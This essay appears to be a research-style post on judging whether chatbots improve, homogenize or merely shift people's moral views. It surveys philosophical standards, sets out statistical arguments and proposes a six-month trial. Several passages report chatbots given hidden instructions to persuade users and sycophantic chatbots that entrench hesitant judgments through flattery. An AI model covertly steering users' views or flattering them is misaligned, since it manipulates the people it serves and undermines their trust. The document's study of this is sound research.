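When Schwitzgebel and colleagues' students bought less meat, the standard for calling this an improvement was the majority view among philosophers who write about eating meat. A student from a family of pig farmers might ask why those philosophers get to decide. Suppose another student, Maya, talks with a chatbot and comes to think that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong. A survey would show the same few points of movement on a scale whether she had learned something about pigs or given in to a persistent chatbot.

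In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) similarly criticize AI systems and institutions that represent people's values only as preferences. Preferences don't include people's reasons for holding them, so the change from accepting slavery to rejecting it looks like an arbitrary change of taste. To call Maya's change an improvement, we need a standard for judging either the view she reached or how she reached it.

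### Abolition as a test case

The safest judgments of improvement are about the past. The Blog of the APA's *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021) argues that we can plausibly say moral progress has happened if we have a plausible moral criterion and good evidence that a change met it. The abolition of slavery easily meets both conditions, because it protected people's most basic interests and historians have documented it thoroughly.

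Peter Singer, who co-wrote the meat study, proposed a more general criterion in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). In his view, people make moral progress when they extend equal concern from their own family or tribe to all human beings, and then to animals that can suffer. Maya's view would be an improvement by this standard.

But people can agree that abolition was right and still disagree about which criterion explains why. Opponents of abortion often compare their cause to abolition because they want the law to protect beings it leaves out. Supporters of abortion rights can make the comparison too, because they object to the state controlling someone's body. Both sides can agree about slavery and keep disagreeing about abortion. Extending concern may not be the only kind of progress, either. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, think people can sometimes make progress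 by ceasing to condemn something.

Hindsight may also distort our view of what counts as improvement. We judge abolition by the views that won, and most colonists in 1688 would have been as sure that slavery was acceptable as we are that it was wrong. Buchanan and Powell reply that we should treat every list of moral advances as provisional, but that we can still ask how reliable people's judgments were, given the conditions in which they made them. Judgments are more reliable when people have good information, hear from those the practice affects, and guard against predictable biases.

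Extreme inequality is one source of such bias. Buchanan and Powell describe a letter, recounted by Alexis de Tocqueville, that a French aristocrat wrote before the Revolution. She writes as a caring grandmother, then mentions approvingly that the authorities tortured a local tax protester to death and hanged thirteen others. Slaveholders were in a similarly bad position to judge slavery, since they profited from it and rarely had to answer enslaved people as equals. This gives us a reason to trust today's verdict on slavery over theirs, beyond the fact that we hold it.

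Agreed cases are therefore most useful for testing other standards. If a standard implied that people's views got worse when they rejected slavery, that would be a strong reason to abandon it. Passing the test is much weaker evidence for a standard, because many conflicting standards pass.

Even a change to a better view may not be moral progress in the fullest sense. Buchanan and Powell reserve that label for changes that involve people's moral capacities or how they use them. If a chatbot had invented a prophecy that frightened a slaveholder into freeing people, those people would have been far better off, but the slaveholder would have been no better at moral thinking. The other standards are mostly about improvement in moral thinking.

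### Reflective equilibrium

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people test their moral views by making them fit together, a method the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in *Reflective Equilibrium*. People begin with judgments they make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. They look for principles that would explain those judgments, consider rival principles and the arguments for them, and revise whatever seems least convincing until everything fits.

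Maya might believe that it is wrong to kick a dog for fun but fine to buy cheap bacon. The principle "don't cause serious suffering for a small pleasure" explains the first belief but seems to conflict with the second. She can give up the bacon, narrow the principle or look for a relevant difference between dogs and pigs. If she seriously considers all three options, her views improve by this standard whether she gives up the bacon or finds a good reason to keep buying it.

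The most serious objection to reflective equilibrium is that views can fit together perfectly and still be terrible. Richard Brandt argued that nobody had given a reason to think that the judgments people start out confident in are credible. Someone convinced that we ought to kill people at random could adjust their other views to match. T. M. Scanlon replies that completing the process doesn't guarantee that a person's principles are justified. When two people end up with different principles, they can go back to where they diverged and ask which of them made the better decision. This is good advice, but reflective equilibrium gives them no basis for judging which decision was better. Critics, including Singer, call the method nearly empty for this reason.

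Chatbots could make people seem to reach reflective equilibrium when they haven't. Rawls suggested setting aside judgments that people make hesitantly. If a sycophantic chatbot makes someone confident in a hesitant judgment without adding a reason for it, the judgment is no longer set aside, though it should be. Joseph Raz criticized Rawls's suggestion on other grounds, and the possibility that chatbots entrench judgments in this way adds to the case against it.

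A chatbot can also make a principle look better supported than it is. Norman Daniels argued that the background theories for a principle should have some support apart from the judgments the principle is meant to explain, because otherwise they add nothing. If one chatbot suggests Maya's principle, the examples that illustrate it and the theory behind it, the three will probably fit together whether or not the principle is good. The chatbot also chooses the order of the examples, and one study found that order affects even professional philosophers' judgments.

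### Full information and fair discussion

Another test of improvement is whether people would hold the new view under much better conditions than they actually face. In Roderick Firth's version, the judge is the ideal observer described earlier, who knows all the non-moral facts and can vividly imagine how everyone is affected. Brandt asked what people would still want after repeatedly and vividly confronting the relevant facts. By this standard, Maya's new view is an improvement if she would still hold it when she fully knew how pigs live and what would happen to farm workers if everyone stopped buying pork.

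Norlin (1995) reviews two objections by the philosopher Connie Rosati to defining what is good for a person as what they would want if fully informed. The first is that a fully informed version of someone may no longer care about the same things. A woman might need empathy she lacks to understand how much her bluntness hurts her friends, and without it she may not care what her empathetic counterpart would want. The second is that nobody could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness, because the two require different sensibilities.

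Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, shows how hard it is to tell moral improvement from mere change by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons no human could understand, and thinks it would be a terrible mistake to create happy puppies instead. Carlsmith can't tell whether his counterpart has seen something precious or gone wrong.

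Norlin suggests a more modest standard, which requires people to know only as much as they are capable of knowing. This avoids relying on an adviser people couldn't understand, but it lets their limitations affect the answer. For example, someone who can't imagine an animal's pain would never have to take it into account.

The modest version can still rule out some changes as improvements. If Maya changed her mind because of an invented statistic, or would change it back if she learned a relevant fact the chatbot left out, her shift fails the test. It is harder to establish that a shift passes, because there is always another relevant fact she might not have heard.

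Jürgen Habermas argues that a moral norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a discussion that excludes nobody and in which only the better argument counts. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt and colleagues applied a practical version of this idea by comparing chatbots with deliberative polls.

Real discussions never fully meet these conditions, and unfair societies can even give participants misleading evidence. Buchanan and Powell point out that if a society denies women an education, women have little chance to show what they could do with one. Everyday experience then seems to confirm the prejudice used to justify excluding them. People may therefore have to reduce an inequality before they can judge it reliably. This need not be circular, because reforms can come in stages. After some women have gone to university, people will have better evidence when they next debate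 women's abilities.

Maya's question raises a different problem, because pigs can't take part in any discussion. Someone could speak for them, but deciding how much weight to give that person's objections already means deciding part of the question under discussion.

### Correcting an error by one's own lights

In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, Taylor thinks we ask too much if we demand a proof that would convince anyone, whatever their starting point. It can be enough to show that moving from one view to another is a gain. We can sometimes see this directly, because the move removes a confusion or contradiction, or takes account of something the person had ignored.

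Taylor's example is Pete, who screams at his parents, treats his younger siblings arrogantly and constantly feels cheated. He realizes that he has been assuming the eldest child is entitled to more. He would never have defended this assumption as a principle, and he rejects it once he sees it clearly. Pete can be confident that his new view of what family members owe each other is better than the old one, even though he hasn't shown that it is the best possible.

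Edelman and colleagues apply a similar idea to AI. They suggest that a new value can improve on an old one by correcting an error or omission in it, or by being more comprehensive. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might come to value respect for the person they are talking to, which explains when each should take priority. Unlike a preference score, a record of how the new value improved on the old one would show what the change had corrected.

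Whole societies can make such moves too. Taylor argues that eighteenth-century spectators at gruesome public executions thought pain mattered, but believed that a horrible crime required a horrible punishment to restore the order of the universe. When people stopped believing in such an order, they lost the reason that had outweighed the pain. Similarly, opponents of votes for women generally accepted that women were human beings who deserved consideration, but argued that they were less capable or had a different natural role. Reformers could attack those excuses with evidence.

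But people can describe almost any change in their moral views as correcting an omission. In a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five, someone who has become more utilitarian can say they had overlooked the five who would die, and someone who has become more deontological can say they had overlooked what they would be doing to the one. People who talked with the opposed chatbots in Lyu and colleagues' experiments could sincerely have said either.

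Taylor's partial answer is to ask whether the reverse change would make an equally good story. Pete could go back to resenting his siblings, but he couldn't plausibly describe this as clearing up a confusion. For the utilitarian and the deontologist, the two stories seem about equally good, so the test doesn't favor either. Taylor accepts that some moral disputes may be impossible to settle by reason, and thinks we can only find out which by trying to settle them.

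People can also resolve a contradiction the wrong way. A slaveholder who thinks slavery is just but feels guilty about selling a child away from her mother could give up the belief or learn to ignore the guilt. Taylor could reply that someone who ignores the guilt is refusing to face something, so only giving up the belief corrects an error. I see no way for the slaveholder himself to be certain of this, because he may regard his guilt as a weakness.

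### Is it enough that people endorse the change later?

A simpler standard is whether people stand by their new view. This has the advantage of letting the person whose view changed decide whether the change was an improvement. Sharma and colleagues' rubric for transcripts relied partly on this standard.

But manipulated people may also endorse what they now believe. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or obvious errors of logic. An altruist who learns that it would have the same effect on him would call that brainwashing, but after reading it he would say he had learned a better way to live from it. If we always trust the later self, any sufficiently thorough manipulation counts as an improvement, but nobody could ever discover that their old values were mistaken if we always sided with the earlier one.

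We could strengthen the standard by asking whether people would still endorse the view after learning exactly how they came to hold it. Pete would, because he came to his view by recognizing an assumption he couldn't defend. Maya might not, if she found out that the chatbot had a hidden instruction to make her a vegetarian and had left out any evidence that didn't help. If she then checked that evidence and still held the view, she would have better grounds for it than the conversation gave her.

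This test would detect much ordinary manipulation, but not manipulation that also changed how people feel about being manipulated. Carlsmith's egoist might learn exactly how the novel had influenced him and be grateful to its author. A person's endorsement of a new value is therefore some evidence that the value is their own, but weak evidence that it is better than the old one.

### What realists, constructivists and relativists mean by "improvement"

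Philosophers also disagree about what these standards are trying to detect. Three common positions would describe an improvement in Maya's view differently:

| Position | Maya's view has improved if |
| --- | --- |
| Moral realism | It is closer to the truth about how people should treat animals, which doesn't depend on what anyone thinks |
| Constructivism | It is closer to what people would conclude by reasoning in the right way |
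| Relativism | It is better by the standards of a particular person or culture |

For a realist, good information and fair discussion are at most ways of finding the right answer, so someone can reach a correct view by accident or a mistaken one through careful reasoning. For a constructivist, ideal reasoning is what makes an answer right. The answer can still be hard to find because, as Buchanan and Powell note, people always reason in less than ideal conditions and can misjudge how far from ideal those conditions are.

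A relativist can accept that Pete's view improved, because it improved by standards he already held. Most of Taylor's examples are therefore compatible with relativism, although Taylor hopes to limit relativism. Relativists have more difficulty with reformers. If the majority's opinion set the standard in 1688, the Quakers who protested against slavery were wrong at the time. A relativist could answer that the protesters appealed to the Golden Rule, which their neighbors also professed. But this answer wouldn't work in a culture without that rule.

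People can judge some changes without settling this dispute. If Maya gives up a false belief about pigs, or notices that she has been applying a principle to dogs but not to pigs for no reason, people who hold any of the three positions can usually count that as a gain. The positions differ when two people have the same facts and consistent views but still weigh an animal's suffering differently. A realist can say one of them is mistaken, even if neither could ever be persuaded, while a relativist may say there is nothing further to be right about.

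### If a chatbot can persuade people of either side

When a chatbot can argue for either side equally well, the fact that it changed someone's mind is no evidence that the new view is right. Call this the symmetry argument. It follows from how evidence works:

odds after = odds before × P(moved \| view is right) / P(moved \| view is wrong)

Suppose Maya thinks there is a 50% chance that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong. She learns that a chatbot arguing for this conclusion would persuade 60% of people like her whether or not the conclusion is true. Being persuaded should then multiply her odds by 0.6 / 0.6 = 1, which leaves them unchanged. If the chatbot would persuade 60% when the conclusion is true and 40% when it is false, being persuaded should multiply her odds by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Her even odds would become 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance.

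Lyu and colleagues' two chatbots come close to the symmetrical case. Each strengthened the inclination it argued for by a similar amount, so we can't tell from these shifts which theory is better.

The argument shows only that Maya can't treat her own change of mind as an additional reason for her new view. That view may still be right, and the chatbot's reasons may have been good. Two equally skilled lawyers might each be able to win over a jury, but one of them may still have presented a genuine alibi. Maya can still examine the reasons themselves.

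Carlsmith considers a related test, which counts against any method of persuasion that would have worked whatever its content. This seems right for a speaker who can talk people into anything. But the test also counts against the way people become attached to whatever town they grew up in, which few would call manipulation. It can also miss harmful influence, since a novel that turns readers into egoists might work because of its content.

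The best reply to the symmetry argument is that some methods may favor the truth. In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, Alexander calls logical debate an "asymmetric weapon", meaning that it works better for people who are right. Alexander expects moving documentaries by equally good filmmakers to be equally convincing, whichever side they support. But in a patient debate between well-informed people who are willing to change their minds, the side that is right should have better evidence. So if equally capable advocates argue both sides and one side is consistently more persuasive, that might be evidence that it is right.

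Researchers can use questions with known answers to test whether arguing for the truth is an advantage. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discuss five of them with an LLM that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Across four experiments, they found limited evidence of such an advantage, which appeared only when people were already very confident in their own answer.

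The test was demanding because the researchers had chosen questions that people find hard. In an earlier trial, students got only 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing between the two options. Truth may have a larger advantage when people know enough to spot a bad argument. Jones and colleagues note that some previous studies did find an advantage for truth.

Their results on trust are more worrying for moral questions. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on a consistently accurate model 67% of the time and on a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they accepted the accurate model's advice 38% of the time and the wrong one's 48% of the time. The researchers conclude that a good record made no difference. Nobody can give Maya this feedback after her conversation about meat. Flattery, which works for either side,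 was also the tactic most closely associated with success.

Even a consistent difference in persuasiveness can have causes other than truth. People may find it easier to accept that they can keep eating bacon than that they must stop. One side may also have a simpler argument or more practice at making it. To check that both sides were argued equally well, someone has to judge the arguments without assuming which conclusion is right, which is difficult when the dispute is partly about what counts as a good reason.

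### When is agreement evidence?

The convergence argument, that agreement brought about by chatbots is a sign that people have found the answer to a moral question, works only to the extent that people's errors are independent. A thousand people who reach the same verdict separately provide much more evidence than a thousand who heard it from the same chatbot.

We can calculate how much more. Assume for the moment that a question has a right answer and that each of n judgments misses it by a random error with variance σ². If any two errors have an average correlation of r, the average of all n judgments has the variance:

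variance of the average = (σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of m independent judgments would have a variance of σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judgments that the n correlated ones are worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 1,000 judgments with r = 0.1, this is 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10. More people hardly help:

| Average correlation of errors | 10 judgments are worth | 1,000 are worth | 1,000,000 are worth |
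| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the correlation between people's errors is r, their judgments can never count as more than 1 / r independent ones, however many people there are. If a popular chatbot raised that correlation from 0.01 to 0.1, a thousand judgments would count as about 10 independent ones instead of 91. People might agree more than before, but their agreement would be weaker evidence that they were right.

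Consulting several chatbots may not help much either. In the test by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, the models' moral rankings had a correlation of 0.94. If their errors were as closely correlated, ten models would provide about as much evidence as 1.06 independent ones. The true figure may be higher, because models can also agree by being right.

The formula assumes that errors average out to zero, which is optimistic because they don't when a whole society shares a prejudice.

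On the other hand, people's agreement can be evidence that they are right even if they didn't form their views in isolation. A thousand mathematicians who check the same proof have all read the same text, but each of them could have found a mistake. Similarly, if a chatbot gives a thousand people an argument about pigs, their agreement is stronger evidence if each of them tried hard to refute it than if they simply accepted it. Its strength depends on how likely they were to notice if the argument was wrong. This is also why people can learn from a deliberative poll, even though the participants influence one another.

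Relativists give moral convergence less weight because they don't think it is evidence of a truth beyond the standards people share. Constructivists care mainly about whether people agreed because they reasoned well.

### Is moral diversity worth keeping?

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defense of diverse opinions in *On Liberty* (1859). An unpopular opinion may be true, so a society that silences it may lose the chance to correct a mistake. More often, Mill thought, competing opinions each contain part of the truth. Even when the accepted view is entirely right, people who never hear it challenged tend to hold it as a prejudice and may forget what it means or stop acting on it.

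The last point matters even to someone who is certain that chatbots have good moral views. If everyone learned from a chatbot that cruelty to animals is wrong and nobody ever had to defend the idea, people might be unable to say whether it applied to a new way of farming fish.

Mill also valued what he called experiments of living, in which people try different ways of life and others can see the results. Buchanan and Powell use the phrase in their argument for gradual reform, which they consider safer than leaping toward a distant ideal that nobody understands. But a society that makes only small improvements may never notice its deepest injustices. They think a society is less likely to miss these injustices if it gives disadvantaged people a serious hearing and tolerates bold experiments. Egan and Weatherson (2004), in *Prankster's Ethics*, likewise argue that people with different beliefs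 can draw attention to possible truths that others would miss.

The world is better without some opinions. Recruiting defenders of slavery to make moral views more diverse would be perverse. Mill largely agreed. He expected the number of undisputed truths to grow as humanity improved, and considered that growth a measure of human well-being. He regretted only that people would no longer practice defending those truths, and wanted teachers to find a substitute for real opponents.

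Whether a fall in diversity is a loss therefore depends partly on how a view disappeared. People who gave up defending slavery had heard the case against it for generations. But if a view about what children owe their parents disappears because the most popular chatbots rarely mention it, nobody has shown it was wrong, and few people may be left who could explain why anyone believed it.

A chatbot could also supply the opposition Mill wanted by arguing for the abandoned view whenever someone asks. That would preserve the arguments, but probably not all their force. Mill thought people should hear an opinion from those who believe it and will defend it as well as they can. A chatbot can describe how three generations share a house, but it hasn't lived in one, and it can't show a skeptical visitor how the arrangement turned out.

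## What study could separate the three outcomes?

Researchers would need a randomized trial that lasts months and has thousands of people in each group to separate improvement, homogenization and mere shift. It would compare chatbots with human discussion and with no discussion, and test how people reason as well as what they conclude. Nobody seems to have run such a trial. The experiments that measured moral verdicts gave people one session with a chatbot and followed them for about two weeks, while the longer trials measured political attitudes or wellbeing.

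### The longest trials so far

The longest trial to measure political attitudes appears to be *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they gave one group's chatbot a hidden instruction to argue against each person's position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The instruction stayed in place for eight weeks. The others kept the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

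Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. In the hidden version, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. When the subject came up, the chatbot typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

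Some of the tenfold gap comes from timing, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a hidden remark could be weeks old when they measured its effect. Chatbots' effects on political attitudes fade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the experiments with elite debaters, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026.

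The trial by Velez and colleagues can't show what ordinary chatbot use does to people's views, because everyone in it used a chatbot. The main results cover average attitudes to one policy, not how much people differed. The researchers cancelled a second follow-up survey because the first effect was so small. Fewer than one in a thousand invited voters enrolled, so the participants may have been unusually open to AI.

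Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 UK adults talk with an AI every weekday for four weeks. Half debated UK policies, with the AI always arguing in favor. The researchers recorded support for each policy before and after each debate, but their main results concern attachment to the AI and wellbeing. They also found a change in one belief with moral implications. People whose AI had been made warmer and more personal came to believe more strongly that AI is conscious, by 5 points out of 100 relative to those with a colder AI. In a separate study, a single conversation had no detectable effect on this belief. Repetition might explain the difference, but so might timing, because the single-conversation group answered a month later, while the other group answered right after its last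 conversation.

Other month-long trials studied different questions. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to have a personal conversation with an AI every day for 28 days, and found that they became lonelier than a control group. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes another 28-day trial of whether people preferred to discuss personal issues with an AI or a human. The study proposed in *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* would track political attitudes for six months, but with only 600 to 900 people in three groups.

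### A six-month trial

A trial of moral views could have six groups of at least 3,000 people, who would discuss the same ten moral questions over six months. One question might be whether to move an aging father into a care home against his wishes. Researchers would randomly encourage people to do one of the following:

- Discuss the questions with an ordinary chatbot. Three groups would do this, each with a different company's model.
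- Discuss them with a chatbot that argues for one side, chosen at random for each person and question.
- Discuss them with other participants, with a new partner each time.
- Carry on as usual, with no assigned discussion.

Participants would have to complete surveys without an AI's help at the start and after three, six and twelve months. The surveys would cover these questions and ten others that nobody had been asked to discuss. If someone had adopted a principle, it should also affect their answers to some of the other ten.

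Some outcomes need more than a rating scale. To test consistency, researchers could check whether verdicts change when they alter irrelevant details of a case, such as whether the parent is a mother or a father. To test whether participants understand the opposing case, researchers could ask them to write it out and have its supporters judge the result. To test behavior, they could measure real choices, such as how much of their payment participants give to charity. These choices should come late in the trial. When Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI and professional fundraisers ask people to donate, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

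At the end of the study, all participants would hear the strongest argument against their current view and say whether they still held it. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts, compared with the group that had no assigned discussion. "Improvement" here means greater accuracy, consistency and responsiveness to reasons.

| Outcome | Improvement | Homogenization | Drift | Entrenchment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
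| Average view | May move | May move | Moves | Stays about the same |
| Spread of views | Either way | Falls | Either way | Stays or grows |
| Factual accuracy | Rises | No prediction | Doesn't rise | Doesn't rise |
| Consistency across reworded cases | Rises | No prediction | Doesn't rise | Doesn't rise |
| Ability to state the opposing case | Rises | No prediction | Doesn't rise | Doesn't rise |
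| Behavior | Follows the new view | May become more alike | Often doesn't follow | Follows the old view |
| Confidence | Depends on the reasons | No prediction | No prediction | Rises |
| View after the best reply | Changes if the reply is good | No prediction | Often changes back | Rarely changes |

Homogenization has few predictions of its own because it can accompany either improvement or drift, so researchers would have to test for it separately.

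The chatbots that argue for one side provide the clearest test of drift. Suppose people rate from 0 to 10 how strongly they agree that the father should decide for himself. Those who heard the case for his freedom average 6, and those who heard the case for his safety average 4. Each group then hears the best reply to the case it heard. If both groups then average about 5.5, the order of the arguments made no lasting difference, as we would expect if people were weighing reasons. If the first group falls to 4 and the second rises to 6, people are following whoever spoke last. If neither group moves, the first advocate's influence has lasted.

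### Results that would remain ambiguous

Even with all these measures, some results would have more than one explanation. If chatbot users become better informed and their moral views become more alike, they may have converged because they learned the same facts, or the chatbot may also have drawn them toward its own values. Researchers could check whether people who learned little converged as much as those who learned a lot, although the two groups might differ in other ways.

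Greater consistency is also ambiguous. Someone who adopts the rule "always do what keeps people safest" will judge reworded cases consistently, but may ignore the father's wishes entirely. Similarly, people may keep their view after the best reply because they have thought it through or because they are unwilling to reconsider it. Giving some participants a weak reply would help distinguish these two groups, since people who respond to reasons should change their views more after a strong reply than after a weak one.

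An increase in spread, like the slight one Hewitt and colleagues found, is also hard to interpret, because it can come from flattery or from people learning different things. Finally, if people on both sides scored well on every measure, the trial couldn't settle whether a father's freedom matters more than his safety.

### Why spread is hard to measure

To compare the spread of two groups, researchers can take the logarithm of the ratio of their standard deviations, a measure that *One dataset, four meta-analyses* describes. If answers are roughly bell-shaped and each group has n people, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in this measure, is:

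standard error ≈ √(1/(2n) + 1/(2n)) = 1/√n

For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. So the number of people needed in each group is:

n ≈ (2.8 / ln(1 − fall))²

| Fall in standard deviation | People needed per group |
| --- | --- |
| 33% | 50 |
| 20% | 160 |
| 10% | 710 |
| 5% | 3,000 |
| 1% | 78,000 |

With 3,000 people per group, the trial could detect a shift in the average as small as 0.07 standard deviations and a fall in spread of about 5% or more. With 50 per group, it would probably miss any fall in spread smaller than a third. Most findings of "no convergence" are therefore weak. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, for example, all three chatbot groups differed from the control group by 0.07 to 0.28 points in the direction of convergence right after the conversation, but the test could reliably detect only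 differences of 0.33 points or more.

Asking each person more questions reduces the number of people the study needs. If answers to the ten questions have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, about 400 people per group would be enough to detect an average fall of 5% in the spread of views across all ten. But a chatbot might narrow the spread of views on care homes and widen it on eating meat, and the average would not show this. Researchers would still need 3,000 people per group to detect a 5% fall on any one question.

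Inconsistent answers can also hide a real fall in the spread of people's views or create a false one. The correlation of 0.66 that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found between ratings a week apart suggests that about a third of the variance is noise. If so, a 10% fall in the standard deviation of people's underlying views would appear as a fall of only 6.5%, and researchers would need about 1,750 people per group to detect it instead of 710. If discussing a question halved the noise, the standard deviation of the answers would fall by 9% even though nobody's underlying view had moved. Asking each question in two wordings would help, because the variation that the two answers share mostly reflects underlying views.

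A shift in the average can also change the spread. In biology, standard deviations often rise with the average, and *Understanding variability* recommends dividing the standard deviation by the average to correct for this. That doesn't work for moral ratings, because the result depends on which way the scale runs. If people rate how wrong an act is from 0 to 10, with an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the result is 0.19. If they rate how acceptable it is instead, the same opinions have an average of 2, and the result is 0.75. A better approach is to choose questions on which the average starts near the middle, so that few people reach the end of the scale.

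### Keeping the groups separate

Over six months, many people in the control group would ask a chatbot for moral advice, and some people in the chatbot groups would stop taking part. If 90% of a chatbot group and 30% of the control group discussed the questions with an AI, the difference between the groups would be only about 60% of the full effect, and the trial would need nearly three times as many people to detect it. Comparing only those who followed instructions would be a mistake, because people who keep up weekly moral discussions for half a year probably differ from those who don't.

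Researchers could instead pay the control group to give up AI. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this for two weeks with ChatGPT users willing to abstain for $40 a week, using software to block more than thirty AI assistants. At that rate, six months for 3,000 people would cost about $3 million. Giving up AI would also change more than people's moral discussions. Participants who abstained for two weeks saw more people in person and felt less lonely than those who abstained for only one day. Any change in their moral views might therefore come from talking with friends. The trial would need both a group that gives up AI and one that carries on as usual.

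People who have asked chatbots for advice for years may keep the resulting views even if they stop using them completely. Social media research has had the same problem. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found that seven weeks with X's algorithmic feed made users' political opinions more conservative than a chronological feed did. Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms had switched such an algorithm off and found no political effect. But as Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* points out, those experiments couldn't show whether the algorithm had already shaped users' views. It would be better to recruit people who have never discussed moral questions with an AI, while there are still enough of them.

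### What only AI companies can do

Outside researchers could run most of this trial. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the French study included 12,365 people. A trial of that size, split evenly into two groups, could detect a fall in spread of about 3.5%. Outside researchers can also study a platform without its owner's cooperation, as in the experiment on X.

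Only the company that runs a chatbot can randomly choose which version millions of people use in everyday life. It could keep 78,000 randomly chosen users on an old model for six months, give another 78,000 a new one, and survey both groups. That would be enough people to detect a 1% difference in the spread of moral views. It would also avoid a weakness of the WildChat analysis by Qiu and colleagues, in which everyone got the new version at the same time. The company could also build two versions that differ only in how strongly they were trained to agree with users, to test whether flattery entrenches people's views.

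Companies can also find relevant conversations without prompting people to have them. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. If conversations about moral questions are as rare, a trial that asks people to have one every week will exaggerate the effect of ordinary use. A company could measure both how often these conversations happen and how they affect people's moral views.

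A company that studies its own chatbot has an interest in finding it harmless, and outsiders can't check results that depend on private transcripts. The company could let independent researchers decide in advance what to measure and publish the results whatever they are. The study would still need surveys, because a transcript doesn't show what someone believes six months later or how they treat their family.

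### Is it ethical to change people's moral views to study them?

A trial participant might come to believe that their father should go into a care home, and act on it, even though the father never agreed to take part. Participants can consent to some risk for themselves but not for others, so researchers should avoid questions on which a participant is about to make a decision that is hard to reverse.

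Informed consent also makes it harder to measure ordinary influence. Velez and colleagues told participants beforehand that they might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them warier than ordinary users. A reasonable compromise would be to tell everyone that some chatbots in the trial argue for one side, without saying which, and let people exclude subjects they don't want to discuss. The chatbots should use only accurate claims and argue only for positions that many thoughtful people hold. These limits would make the trial less informative about manipulation, but researchers can study that in separate, shorter experiments on less important questions.

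Researchers usually explain the study to participants at the end and correct anything false they were told. Kirk and colleagues provided educational resources every week, gave participants a button to end a conversation and report harm, and explained their aims when the study ended. A changed value is harder to address than a false belief. If a participant now cares more about her father's freedom, the researchers can't call this an error, and trying to change her back would be another attempt to influence her. They can tell her what the chatbot was instructed to do and give her the best case for the other side. The trial already includes that case as its final test, so giving participants this protection wouldn't distort the results.

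In company experiments, users who accept the terms of service haven't knowingly agreed to a study of their moral views. Companies already change their models for millions of people, usually without finding out how this affects users' values. Giving a new model to a random half of users first needs less justification than building a version to change people's moral views, because everyone would have received the new model anyway. Surveying those users about their values would still require their consent.
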